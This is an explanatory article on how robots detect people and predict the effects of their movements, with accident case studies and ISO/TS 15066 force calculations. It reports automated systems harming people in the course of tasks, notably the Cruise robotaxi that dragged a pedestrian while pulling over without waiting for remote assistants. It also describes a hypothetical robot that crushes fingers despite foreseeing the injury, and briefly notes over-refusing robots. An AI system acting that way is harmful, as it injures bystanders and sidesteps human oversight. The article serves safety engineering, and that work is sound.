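# How Robots Sense People and Foresee the Effects of Their Own Movements

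## What must a robot notice and foresee to avoid hurting someone?

A robot uses sensors to detect its surroundings, computes a movement, and carries it out with motors. It can move with enough weight and force to injure people, even when no part breaks and no one intends harm. Robot safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent such injuries. For decades robots worked in factories, where designers tried to prevent injuries by ruling out interaction between people and robots, as Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) recount in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*. Accidents happened mainly during line work, maintenance and programming. A robot that cleans a railway station, however, can have an accident at any moment of its normal work, and it may hurt a passer-by who doesn't know how it works.

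Robots differ in how close they come to people. A fenced factory arm is strong, fast and bolted down, and a barrier keeps people away from it. A collaborative arm is usually lighter and slower, and shares a bench with a worker. Mobile robots travel through warehouses, hospitals and streets. Salvini and colleagues put their weight at 20 to 250 kilograms and their expected speed at up to 2 metres a second. A driverless car is a mobile robot that travels at road speed, so its collisions involve far more energy. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person, so it can use spaces built for people, but it can also fall on someone. The newest kind is the household robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which is a learned model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. This robot attempts chores it wasn't specifically programmed to do, in rooms that no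 safety engineer has inspected.

### Sensing, predicting, choosing, moving

A robot that works near people repeats a loop, usually many times a second. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) breaks this loop into functions. A perception function interprets the sensor data, and the robot updates a record of itself and its surroundings. A planner or a learned policy then proposes an action, and control software turns it into motor commands. The movement changes the room, the sensors register the change, and the loop starts again. In a vision-language-action model, one network may perform most of these functions in a single pass, but the robot still needs all of them.

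Detection and anticipation are the parts of the loop that matter most for avoiding injuries. Detection means registering from sensor data that a person, or part of a person, is present at a given place. Anticipation means working out what will happen next before acting, and it includes two different jobs. Motion prediction estimates where a person will be over the next moments. Effect prediction estimates what the robot's own action will do to objects and people, including those the robot never touches. Many machines work without either kind of prediction. An arm that halts when someone opens its gate, for example, is safe as long as the gate is the only way in.

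Information can be missing, outdated or wrong at any point in a robot's loop of sensing and acting. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot drink past a person or a dog. The software's safety rule may omit the dog, the observation used to approve the route may be out of date by the time the robot moves, or the arm may not move as predicted. Passing a safety check therefore shows only that an action was acceptable under one model of the danger, given one set of evidence at one moment.

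### A door and a child's fingers

Suppose someone tells a household robot to close a door. A child on the far side has their fingers in the gap between the door's hinged edge and the frame. The robot pushes at the handle, most of a metre away, and the closing gap crushes the child's fingers. The robot has done what it was told without touching anyone. Four different faults can cause this injury, so an investigator could not tell from the injury alone what went wrong.

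The robot may not detect the child. The door panel may block the camera's view, the camera may be pointing at the handle, or the software may find a child in the room but not the hand. Nothing later in the loop can make up for this missed detection, because the planner's model of the scene contains no fingers. Short of better sensors, the best remedy is for the robot to keep track of what it cannot see. Tsai and colleagues recommend that a robot unsure about a hidden relationship between objects look from another viewpoint or ask the user before it moves anything. This advice also applies to a door when the robot can't see the far side.

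The robot could also detect the child, including the hand, but fail to foresee what the swinging door will do. Its planned arm movement stays well clear of the child, so a check for collisions between arm and child finds no problem. Even with a sharper camera, the robot would miss the danger unless it represented the door as a rigid panel turning on a hinge, worked out that the gap closes as the panel turns, and recognized that the fingers inside it would be caught.

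A robot can foresee that closing a door will injure someone's fingers and close it anyway, because nothing in it can override the task. Such a robot is easy to build. A language model on board might correctly predict the injury if asked, while a separate policy, trained to complete chores, sends the motor commands and never receives the answer. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* warns of machines that interpret commands too literally or without deliberating about the consequences. A remedy needs authority over the motors. It could be a safety filter, which checks each commanded movement and alters or blocks it if it would lead to harm, or it could be refusal, where the robot declines to start or continue the action. Tsai and colleagues make the large assumption that the task software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and they say that a compromised mechanism needs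 a separate analysis.

Finally, the override may come too late. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the door swings at 40 degrees a second, and the gap grips a finger once the door is within 20 degrees of shut. The robot needs 0.3 seconds to sense and decide, then 0.2 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. The door travels 12 degrees during the delay and 4 during the braking, for a total of 16. If the child's hand enters the gap when the door is 40 degrees open, the door stops at 24 degrees and the fingers are safe. If the hand enters at 30 degrees, the door stops at 14 degrees, after it has caught the fingers, even with flawless detection and a working brake. Motion prediction could give the robot more time if it slowed down when it saw the child reaching.

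These faults can combine in a single run, and repairing one may only expose another. Tsai and colleagues propose a way to find out which faults a robot has. In their example, a desk lamp's cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The tester keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher fixed, and varies only whether moving the lamp can pull the pitcher. The same method works for the door. The tester puts a dummy child in the same spot each time, in plain view, with its hand in the hinge gap in one run and flat on the wall beside it in the other. A robot that closes the door both times has a fault somewhere between seeing the hand and stopping the motor. If it refuses both times, it injures nobody, but it probably hasn't understood the hinge either, and refusing safe requests will soon frustrate its owner.

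### Harm at a distance

A robot can harm someone directly, by striking or trapping them with its body, or indirectly, through something else, such as a load it drops, a cord it drags, or a door it moves. The lamp is the clearest example of indirect harm, because the arm can follow a collision-free path and the lamp's cord can still pull the pitcher off the table.

The difference matters because much of classical robot safety is based on the distance between the robot and the person, which a sensor can measure. Indirect harm depends on relationships, such as what a cord is looped around or whether a cup is full, and the list of relationships that might matter in a home has no obvious end. Indirect harm can also outlast the task. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a job while carrying a filled container must still put the container down safely before the situation is safe.

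A robot can also hurt someone through a chain of reactions that includes other people. Salvini and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot accompanying a powered wheelchair through a crowded airport. The humanoid gently touches the shoulder of a person blocking its way, who turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. It throws its arms forward to recover and hits a passer-by, but the arm is built to yield, so it bounces off without harming them. The recoil spins the humanoid towards the wheelchair, which computes a free path and jerks out of the way, rolling over a frail elderly person's foot. The scenario is contrived, but almost every step in it is a protective reaction working as designed, and the last one causes the injury. A robot therefore needs to predict the effects of its evasive movements as well as those of its tasks.

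### Why a rule against harm is not enough

People new to the subject often ask why engineers do not just program robots never to hurt anyone. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave this idea its famous form in 1942 with his First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through its own inaction.

The first half of the law could be programmed roughly as a rule that rejects a movement *a* if the predicted harm *H(a, p)* exceeds some limit for any person *p* in the robot's record of the scene. The rule needs two inputs from elsewhere, a list of people and a prediction of harm. If the robot has missed the child, the list is empty and the rule permits every movement. If the child is on the list but the robot has no model of hinges, *H* is zero and the rule permits the push. In both cases, the robot has obeyed the First Law according to its own record.

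Asimov built plots on robots that do harm because of what they don't know. Bartneck (2021), in a podcast episode called *The Laws Of Robotics*, describes one from the novel *The Naked Sun*, in which a robot poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and a second robot, also unaware, hands the arrow to a boy. Clarke (1993), whose *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* treats the stories as thought experiments in engineering, notes that a character in the same novel accuses roboticists of fraud for leaving out the words that limit the law to what the robot knows. Clarke adds the case of a robot untrained in first aid that moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord. He concludes that poor sensing, perception or reasoning would undermine the laws, however well they were worded. Bartneck points to a problem worse than ignorance, that a robot may not know that it is ignorant.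 If it wrongly records the far side of a door as empty rather than unseen, it has no reason to go and look.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, is the roboticist people most often quote on this. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) reports him as saying that his company's robots do not follow the laws for a simple reason: "I can't build Asimov's laws in them." Brooks gives no further explanation there, so the quotation doesn't show that he had the argument about empty lists in mind. Singer objects more broadly that the laws are a plot device and that armed military robots exist to cause harm. He also quotes another roboticist, Daniel Wilson, who complained that the laws are in English and asked how anyone was supposed to program that.

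In an earlier interview, Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), Brooks said that vision systems had become really good at tracking moving objects and recognising faces and human bodies, but were still lousy at telling a cup from a telephone, or an old person from a young one. A robot with such a system might have detected the child in the doorway without recognising the door.

Large pretrained models have made it much easier for robots to recognise objects such as cups, but working out what a scene implies is still hard. Tsai and colleagues cite CORE, a system that infers safety rules from a robot's camera images, marks the places the robot must keep out of, and enforces those boundaries. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, its failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, never from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials of one system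 are thin evidence, but they are consistent with the argument about the First Law that a robot can follow a prohibition and still fail because its understanding of the situation is wrong.

A robot does not need to recognise people to avoid hurting them if it can treat everything in its path as a person and stop. Many mobile robots do something close to this, but it causes false alarms, in which the robot reacts to a person or hazard that is not there. The approach fails when the task requires bringing two surfaces together. To close a door, for example, a robot has to bring it up to its frame, so it must know whether there is a hand in between.

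### Three ways to keep people safe

The oldest way to prevent a robot from hurting people is to keep them away from it, and for a long time this was preferred to having the robot sense and anticipate them. A fence works even if the robot has little intelligence, protects people from failures nobody thought of, and lets the robot be as fast and strong as the work requires. But a fence is useless when the robot has to work close to people, for example to hand someone a cup.

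A second strategy, called power and force limiting, caps the robot's speed, force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure people. Its main advantage is that it still protects people the robot has failed to detect. But the caps apply where the robot touches things, and harm can happen elsewhere. A robot can scald someone with hot coffee however gently it tips the cup, and because a door is a lever, a mild push at the handle can cause a severe squeeze at the hinge. The caps also reduce how much useful work the robot can do.

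The third strategy is to enable the robot to notice people and foresee harm. Salvini and colleagues hold that robots among pedestrians need enough sensing and control to be fully aware of their environment. In 2021 they postulated, without measuring it, that the robots then in public spaces fell short. Only this strategy lets a strong robot work close to people and detect whether a door has fingers in it, but it also has the most parts that can fail. Rodney Brooks, who wrote his Three Laws of Robotics after almost five decades in the field, seems to expect such failures. His second law is that robots sharing a space with people must not take away those people's agency, particularly when the robots are failing, as they inevitably will at times.

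In practice designers mix the strategies, and can do so very cheaply. Parents already buy plastic strips that cover the hinge gap of a door. Such a strip acts as a fence a few centimetres wide. It would protect the child's fingers even from a robot that could not see, but it would not help with the lamp cord.

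## What has happened when robots missed a person or misjudged what came next?

In robot accidents, several things usually go wrong within a few seconds, and how much anyone can learn afterwards depends on what the machine recorded. Driverless cars log what their software detects and predicts, so investigators have reconstructed a few of their crashes almost moment by moment. Accidents with factory arms and show robots tend to leave less evidence, often just a security video and a statement from the police or the owner.

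### Robots that could not detect a person

On 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check that this one was running properly. The robot seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

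The first account, a Yonhap news agency report in The Malaysian Insight's *S. Korean man killed by industrial robot* (2023), cited police who thought the robot had malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. A day later, a police official contradicted this in The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press report, saying it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The robot's sensors were there to identify boxes, and security video indicated that the man had approached it carrying one, which probably triggered it. Police thought human error was more likely, but they were still looking for defects.

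The correction changes the remedy. Better training might reduce errors in a robot whose recognition software mistakes people for boxes, but this robot seems to have had no category for people at all. Its sensor probably worked correctly, because there was a box in front of it, but no part of the machine could register the man holding the box.

A robot built to work behind a fence may be unable to detect someone who gets inside. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes an early death on its page *Robotics*. A worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* list a worker who died in January 2021 after getting caught in a robotic palletizer, the same general kind of machine as the one in Goseong, and another who broke a leg in August 2020 while adjusting a sensor.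 These one-line entries don't show why the machines had power or whether they could sense anyone.

People who install, repair or adjust robots sometimes have to stand within reach of a machine that is switched on. The usual protection is an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate, but it interferes with this work. A sensor that detected a person beside the arm would protect a technician who had gone through the gate for a good reason. But a technician who has bypassed the interlock to watch the robot run may well bypass the sensor too. The records are too brief to show how many of these deaths better sensing or anticipation would have prevented.

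### A pedestrian the car lost track of

A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, detected a pedestrian in San Francisco and then lost track of her. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using an investigation Cruise commissioned.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the far crosswalk, and a woman then entered it against her signal. The robotaxi had been tracking her for half a minute. Its software predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, so it sped up from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while she crossed in front of it. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

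The woman reached the Nissan's lane and stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By then the robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not take this into account. The Nissan hit her at 35 kilometres an hour, in view of the robotaxi's camera. About a second later the robotaxi dropped its track of her, and after that it identified her only intermittently. When she came off the Nissan into the robotaxi's lane, she was 6.5 metres ahead. Braking immediately would still have avoided a collision. Instead, the robotaxi sped up slightly, sent its first braking command half a second later, and struck her at 30 kilometres an hour.

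It braked only because a crude rule made the software treat an unidentified object in the road as a possible person.

The car's front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath. Its collision detection system classed the impact as a side collision, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over to get out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 12 kilometres an hour. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software only briefly detected the legs and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one of its wheels was spinning, which it treated as a fault in its own motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see what was happening, but the car had started to pull over without waiting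 for them.

The investigators found no hardware or software failure, but they said one contributing factor was that the car did not anticipate that the woman might end up back in its lane. Some Cruise staff thought this was asking too much and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman notes that the investigators thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. The first impact is open to reasonable disagreement, but the dragging is harder to excuse. The investigators conceded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman advises readers to assume that these documents show Cruise in the best possible light, so the admissions in them are more convincing than the excuses.

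Cruise later left the robotaxi business, according to NBC Miami. In May 2025 a competitor, Zoox, reported a related weakness. An e-scooter rider had run into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fallen beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision. Zoox confirmed that a stopped or creeping car could set off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. The company described the defect to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), and updated the software on the 270 affected vehicles.

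In both cases the person was on the ground close to the car, where sensors can have blind spots. When a car's sensors lose someone that close, the person is almost certainly still there. If the software had kept a record of each person until it could confirm that they had left, both cars would probably have stayed still.

### Detection without a correct prediction

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 metres away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, obtained the car's logs. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled her and where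 it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
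| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The wrong labels led to wrong predictions because the software worked out an object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. Without that history it could not calculate a speed, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the usual goal made the prediction wrong, because the software had labelled her a vehicle or bicycle, and these normally travel along a lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the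 label changed.

Uber's software could still have stopped the car in time if it had correctly predicted the woman's path when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. At its speed of about 20 metres a second, the car would travel about 26 metres during the 1.4-second build-up and another 16 under full braking, for a total of 42. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres away, which left about 0.4 seconds to react. By the time the software placed her in the car's path, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop.

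The software took more than four seconds to foresee the danger, and even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, for the software to check the hazard or the human operator to take over. When the second had passed, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

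The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated how this braking would have performed, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, so the real results might have been worse. The braking would have started only 1.4 seconds before impact, about when Uber's software recognised the emergency, but in the successful runs the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear.

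The NTSB named the operator in the driver's seat, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had relied mainly on the operator to catch the system's mistakes but had not done enough to make sure she was watching.

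In May 2025, two weeks before it reported the e-scooter problem, Zoox recalled its software over another wrong prediction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the problem occurred at speeds above 40 miles an hour, when another car moved slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The robotaxi could make what Zoox called an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, plan its own path accordingly, and then be unable to respond in time. An empty Zoox robotaxi had collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April, injuring nobody.

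Uber's software predicted that a woman who was walking would stay still, and Zoox's predicted that a stopped car would move. Both cars, like Cruise's, acted on a single expected future. Koopman concludes that high confidence about where a pedestrian is heading can be a risky reason to accelerate. A planner that considered more than one possible future could slow the car until it was clear which was right. It would have to brake gently, because needless hard braking also injures people. NHTSA linked such braking by Zoox cars to four collisions, three of them with injuries.

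### A car door and a hand

On 17 January 2026 a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco hit the driver's door of a parked car as a man was getting out. The man declined to answer questions, but his manager told the news site Mission Local (2026) that he had been trying to open the door when the robotaxi smashed his hand, and that he also had neck and back pain. Zoox said the robotaxi had not struck the man. It said he had suddenly opened the door into the robotaxi's path, and that the robotaxi had identified the opening door and tried to avoid it, but contact was unavoidable.

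Both accounts can be true, because a car that hits a door can injure the hand of someone holding it without touching the person directly. The household robot crushes the child's fingers in the same way, by pushing a handle.

If Zoox is right, the vehicle's detection worked but its response came too late. Whether it could have responded in time depends on how much time passed between the door's first movement and the impact. Zoox said it would show its video to regulators but would not release it publicly. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1540*, police opened an investigation and the California Department of Motor Vehicles reviewed the crash.

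Zoox's statement also leaves out the seconds before the door moved. Experienced cyclists ride well clear of parked cars because they expect doors to open. A robotaxi could do the same, or slow down when it detects someone in the driver's seat. California law forbids opening a car door into traffic unless it is reasonably safe, so Zoox may not be legally to blame, but a robotaxi sometimes has to allow for other people's mistakes to avoid injuries.

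### Kicks at robot shows

In June 2026 a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identified the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and reported that the boy was not seriously hurt. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reported that his parents went to the police. The magazine China Newsweek reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) that the park had put up no solid barrier and that many children were standing close by.

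RT en Español, a Russian state-run outlet, reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents complained that staff were controlling the robot and that it was not acting autonomously. If they are right, a person may have chosen the kick, and any ability the robot had to detect people may have played no part.

On 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in the Chinese city of Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while her kindergarten class was standing around it. Her mother, who watched the security video, told Ziniu News, in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), that the robot took two steps forward and spun round with its leg raised while her daughter stood still. The girl lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly.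 The mother said her family had repeatedly asked for the robot's logs and an investigation report, but nobody had produced either.

If the museum is right, the operator failed at effect prediction because he did not foresee how far the leg would reach after two steps. A robot could predict this quite easily. The movements in a set routine are known beforehand, so software can calculate which part of the floor the robot's limbs will sweep over. The robot would still have to detect whether anyone was standing there, and be able to stop if someone was.

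In March 2026, staff at a shopping centre in Linyi put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot's leg hit a boy in the middle of a martial-arts sequence. The rental company said the robot could not promptly interrupt a routine once it had received the command, according to the business outlet Yicai's *湖北襄阳等地机器人表演伤人 谁该为安全兜底？* (2026). Better detection alone would not have helped, because the robot could not have acted on it quickly enough. In Shaanxi province the same month, a dancing humanoid hit a boy in the face even though it was performing in a cordoned-off area, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026).

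Zhou Di, an engineer who spoke to Yicai, doubts that show robots can be trusted to recognise danger, because crowds easily block their sensors, children run around unpredictably, and the robots do not always avoid people reliably while moving. He also said that many shows keep the robots' force and range of movement high for effect, and that operators may be unfamiliar with the emergency stop or unable to reach it easily.

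### What the counts can show

The best counts of injuries from factory robots come from the United States. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* identified 41 deaths over 26 years through a keyword search of official records, which misses any death whose record lacks the keywords. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) analysed OSHA's severe-injury reports and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

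These numbers are small, but they are not rates. Working out how dangerous a type of robot is also requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours people spend near it, and nobody has published that for most types. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 75.7% of claims involved robotic arms for collaborative work in a shared workspace. This might mean that such arms are dangerous, or only that many people work beside them. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and bodily reactions, which detecting people would do little to prevent.

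The run of accidents at Chinese robot shows has the same problem. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and a forecast that it would pass 10 billion in 2026. If the market grows that much, the number of injured children could rise steeply even if each show became safer.

Driverless cars are the main exception, because their operators record how far they drive. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, compared its cars with human drivers over many millions of miles and found that its cars were in far fewer injury crashes. There is far less evidence for any other kind of robot, but this analysis is the company's own. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymo did not have a great recent record of transparency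 with its data.

Waymo's comparison also measures the whole system, including sensing, prediction, driving style and the company's choice of routes. A car that keeps to the speed limit and has no tired or drunk driver could injure fewer people than human drivers do, even if it detected pedestrians no better than they do.

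## How much force injures a person, and why is a closing door worse than a bump?

A robot arm that knocks a free hand aside may barely hurt it, but the same arm at the same speed can break bones if it catches the hand against a table. Engineers call the first case transient contact, a brief blow after which the body part can recoil. The second is clamping, or quasi-static contact in the language of standards, in which two surfaces trap the body part. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets separate limits for the two. A contact counts as transient if it lasts less than half a second, and for most of the body the permitted force is then twice as high as in clamping.

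The limit is lower for clamping than for a bump, partly because living tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. A free hand also moves away with the arm that hits it, so it absorbs only part of the arm's energy, while a hand trapped against a table absorbs nearly all of it. The motor may then keep pushing on the trapped hand. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that one collision can include both kinds of contact, because a sustained push often follows the first blow.

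### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision depends on the robot's speed and mass and on how soft the person's body is at the point of contact, so a designer can't set it directly. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts each force limit into a speed limit, and Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the steps of that conversion.

The robot and the body part can be modeled as two masses joined by a spring that represents the flesh. The robot's effective mass, *M*, is the mass that resists a push at the point of contact. It is usually less than the whole robot's mass and changes with the arm's posture. The body part has an effective mass *m*, and its flesh has a stiffness *k*, the force needed to compress it by a given distance.

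The robot arrives at speed *v* and the flesh compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is *Mv*/(*M* + *m*). By then the robot has lost more kinetic energy than the body part has gained. The difference, *E*, is stored in the compressed flesh:

*E* = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *Mm*/(*M* + *m*)

A spring under a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal, with *F* at its permitted limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

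*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot arm's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 280 newtons (N) for transient contact, so the arm may hit a free hand at up to 1.35 metres a second. A hand pinned to a table behaves as if its mass were infinite, and its limit is 140 N, so the permitted speed falls to 0.15 metres a second, about a ninth of the speed allowed for a free hand.

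That second figure follows the method Zanella and colleagues recommend for pinned body parts. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for clamping but leaves the mass of the hand at 0.6 kg, which in this example would allow a speed of 0.68 metres a second. According to the model, an arm moving at that speed would squeeze a pinned hand with about 640 N, more than four times the limit. Zanella and colleagues also criticise the estimate of the robot's mass. It is often too high, which slows the robot for no benefit, but in some postures it is too low, which makes the calculated speed unsafe.

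### Where the limits come from

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for twelve body regions, six of which are below. The last column gives the energy the flesh stores at the clamping limit, calculated with the spring formula.

| Body region | Clamping limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Energy at the limit (joules) |
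|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.03 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.39 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.48 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.61 |

A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg. The thigh's effective mass is that of a whole person because someone standing can't easily pull a leg away. The specification doesn't double the skull and face limits for a brief blow.

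ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for installing industrial robots, includes the limits unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the limits are in an annex that is formally only guidance. However, the standard's main text now requires the firm that installs a robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

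These are limits for pain, not injury. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) funded a study with the University of Mainz in which researchers slowly pressed a plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find when pain began. The plunger was small and angular, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* records that the results went into ISO/TS 15066. They mainly supplied its pressure limits, while the force limits, including the 140 N for hands, came from earlier literature surveys. According to a later report for DGUV, no experiments with human subjects had ever verified the existing limits.

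Researchers then tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for blows and a slow press for pinching. DGUV's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) applies the results. For a blow to the back of the hand, it gives a limit of 250 N, close to the 280 N from doubling the specification's value. For a blow to the arm, it gives 150 N, measured on a device about as stiff as an upper arm. Doubling the specification's value for the upper arm gives 300 N, so the official limit for a blow there may be twice as high as it should be.

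Pain starts at a much lower force than injury. Early experiments suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force at which pain starts, so a robot that slightly exceeds a limit will probably hurt someone without injuring them. The volunteers were adults, so it is unclear how much of this margin a child has.

### A 50-newton push and a crushed finger

The example of the household robot closing a door on a child's fingers shows what these limits leave out. Suppose the door weighs 30 kg, is 0.9 metres wide, and has a free edge moving at 0.5 metres a second. The kinetic energy of a uniform door turning on its hinges is one sixth of its mass times the square of its edge speed, or 1.25 joules here.

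A robot pushes a door with 50 N at a handle 0.85 metres from the hinge, while a person's finger is in the gap 3 centimetres from the hinge. The push has a turning effect of 50 × 0.85 = 42.5 newton-metres. To hold the door still, the finger has to supply the same turning effect at a much shorter distance from the hinge, so the force on it is 42.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 1,400 N. That is roughly the weight of 140 kg and ten times the clamping limit for a hand.

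The force sensor in the robot's wrist still registers 50 N, about a third of that limit, so checking the robot's own contact force would not reveal a problem. Even a robot that detects collisions at 50 N, the default assumption in DGUV's table, would stop only once the finger was already under about 1,400 N. If the robot then held its position, the finger would stay trapped.

Letting go of the handle would not be enough either. The moving door carries nearly ten times the 0.13 joules that a finger stores when squeezed to the clamping limit. In the spring model, the door's momentum alone would squeeze the finger with about 430 N. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to close the door at less than 0.16 metres a second. It would also have to push with no more than 5 N, the weight of half a litre of water, even after the door had stopped. Many doors need a firmer push than that to latch.

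The calculation treats the door as rigid, the finger as a simple spring and the hinges as frictionless, so a real door could give a somewhat lower force. But a finger 1.5 centimetres from the hinge would bear twice the calculated force, while the same steady push would squeeze a finger at the door's free edge with only 47 N. The robot therefore can't judge the danger from how hard it is pushing alone. It also has to know where the finger is and predict how the door will swing.

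### Can a robot be too weak to hurt anyone?

Some designers try to make a robot so light, soft or weak that it can't injure anyone, even when it fails to notice them. Collaborative robots, or cobots, such as the UR5 and ABB's YuMi have light arms with rounded edges, and many cobots stop when they detect a collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe research designs that go further, including an arm with a spring and a damper in its joints and a joint whose stiffness can change. In soft robots, much of the body gives way on contact.

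The speed formula supports this approach. If the arm in the earlier example had an effective mass of 2 kg instead of 12, it could hit someone's chest at 1.3 metres a second instead of 0.6 without exceeding the transient limit. A weak enough machine at the packing plant in Goseong would not have crushed the man, but it might also have been too weak to lift the boxes. A spring in a joint also softens a collision without relying on software that could misclassify a child.

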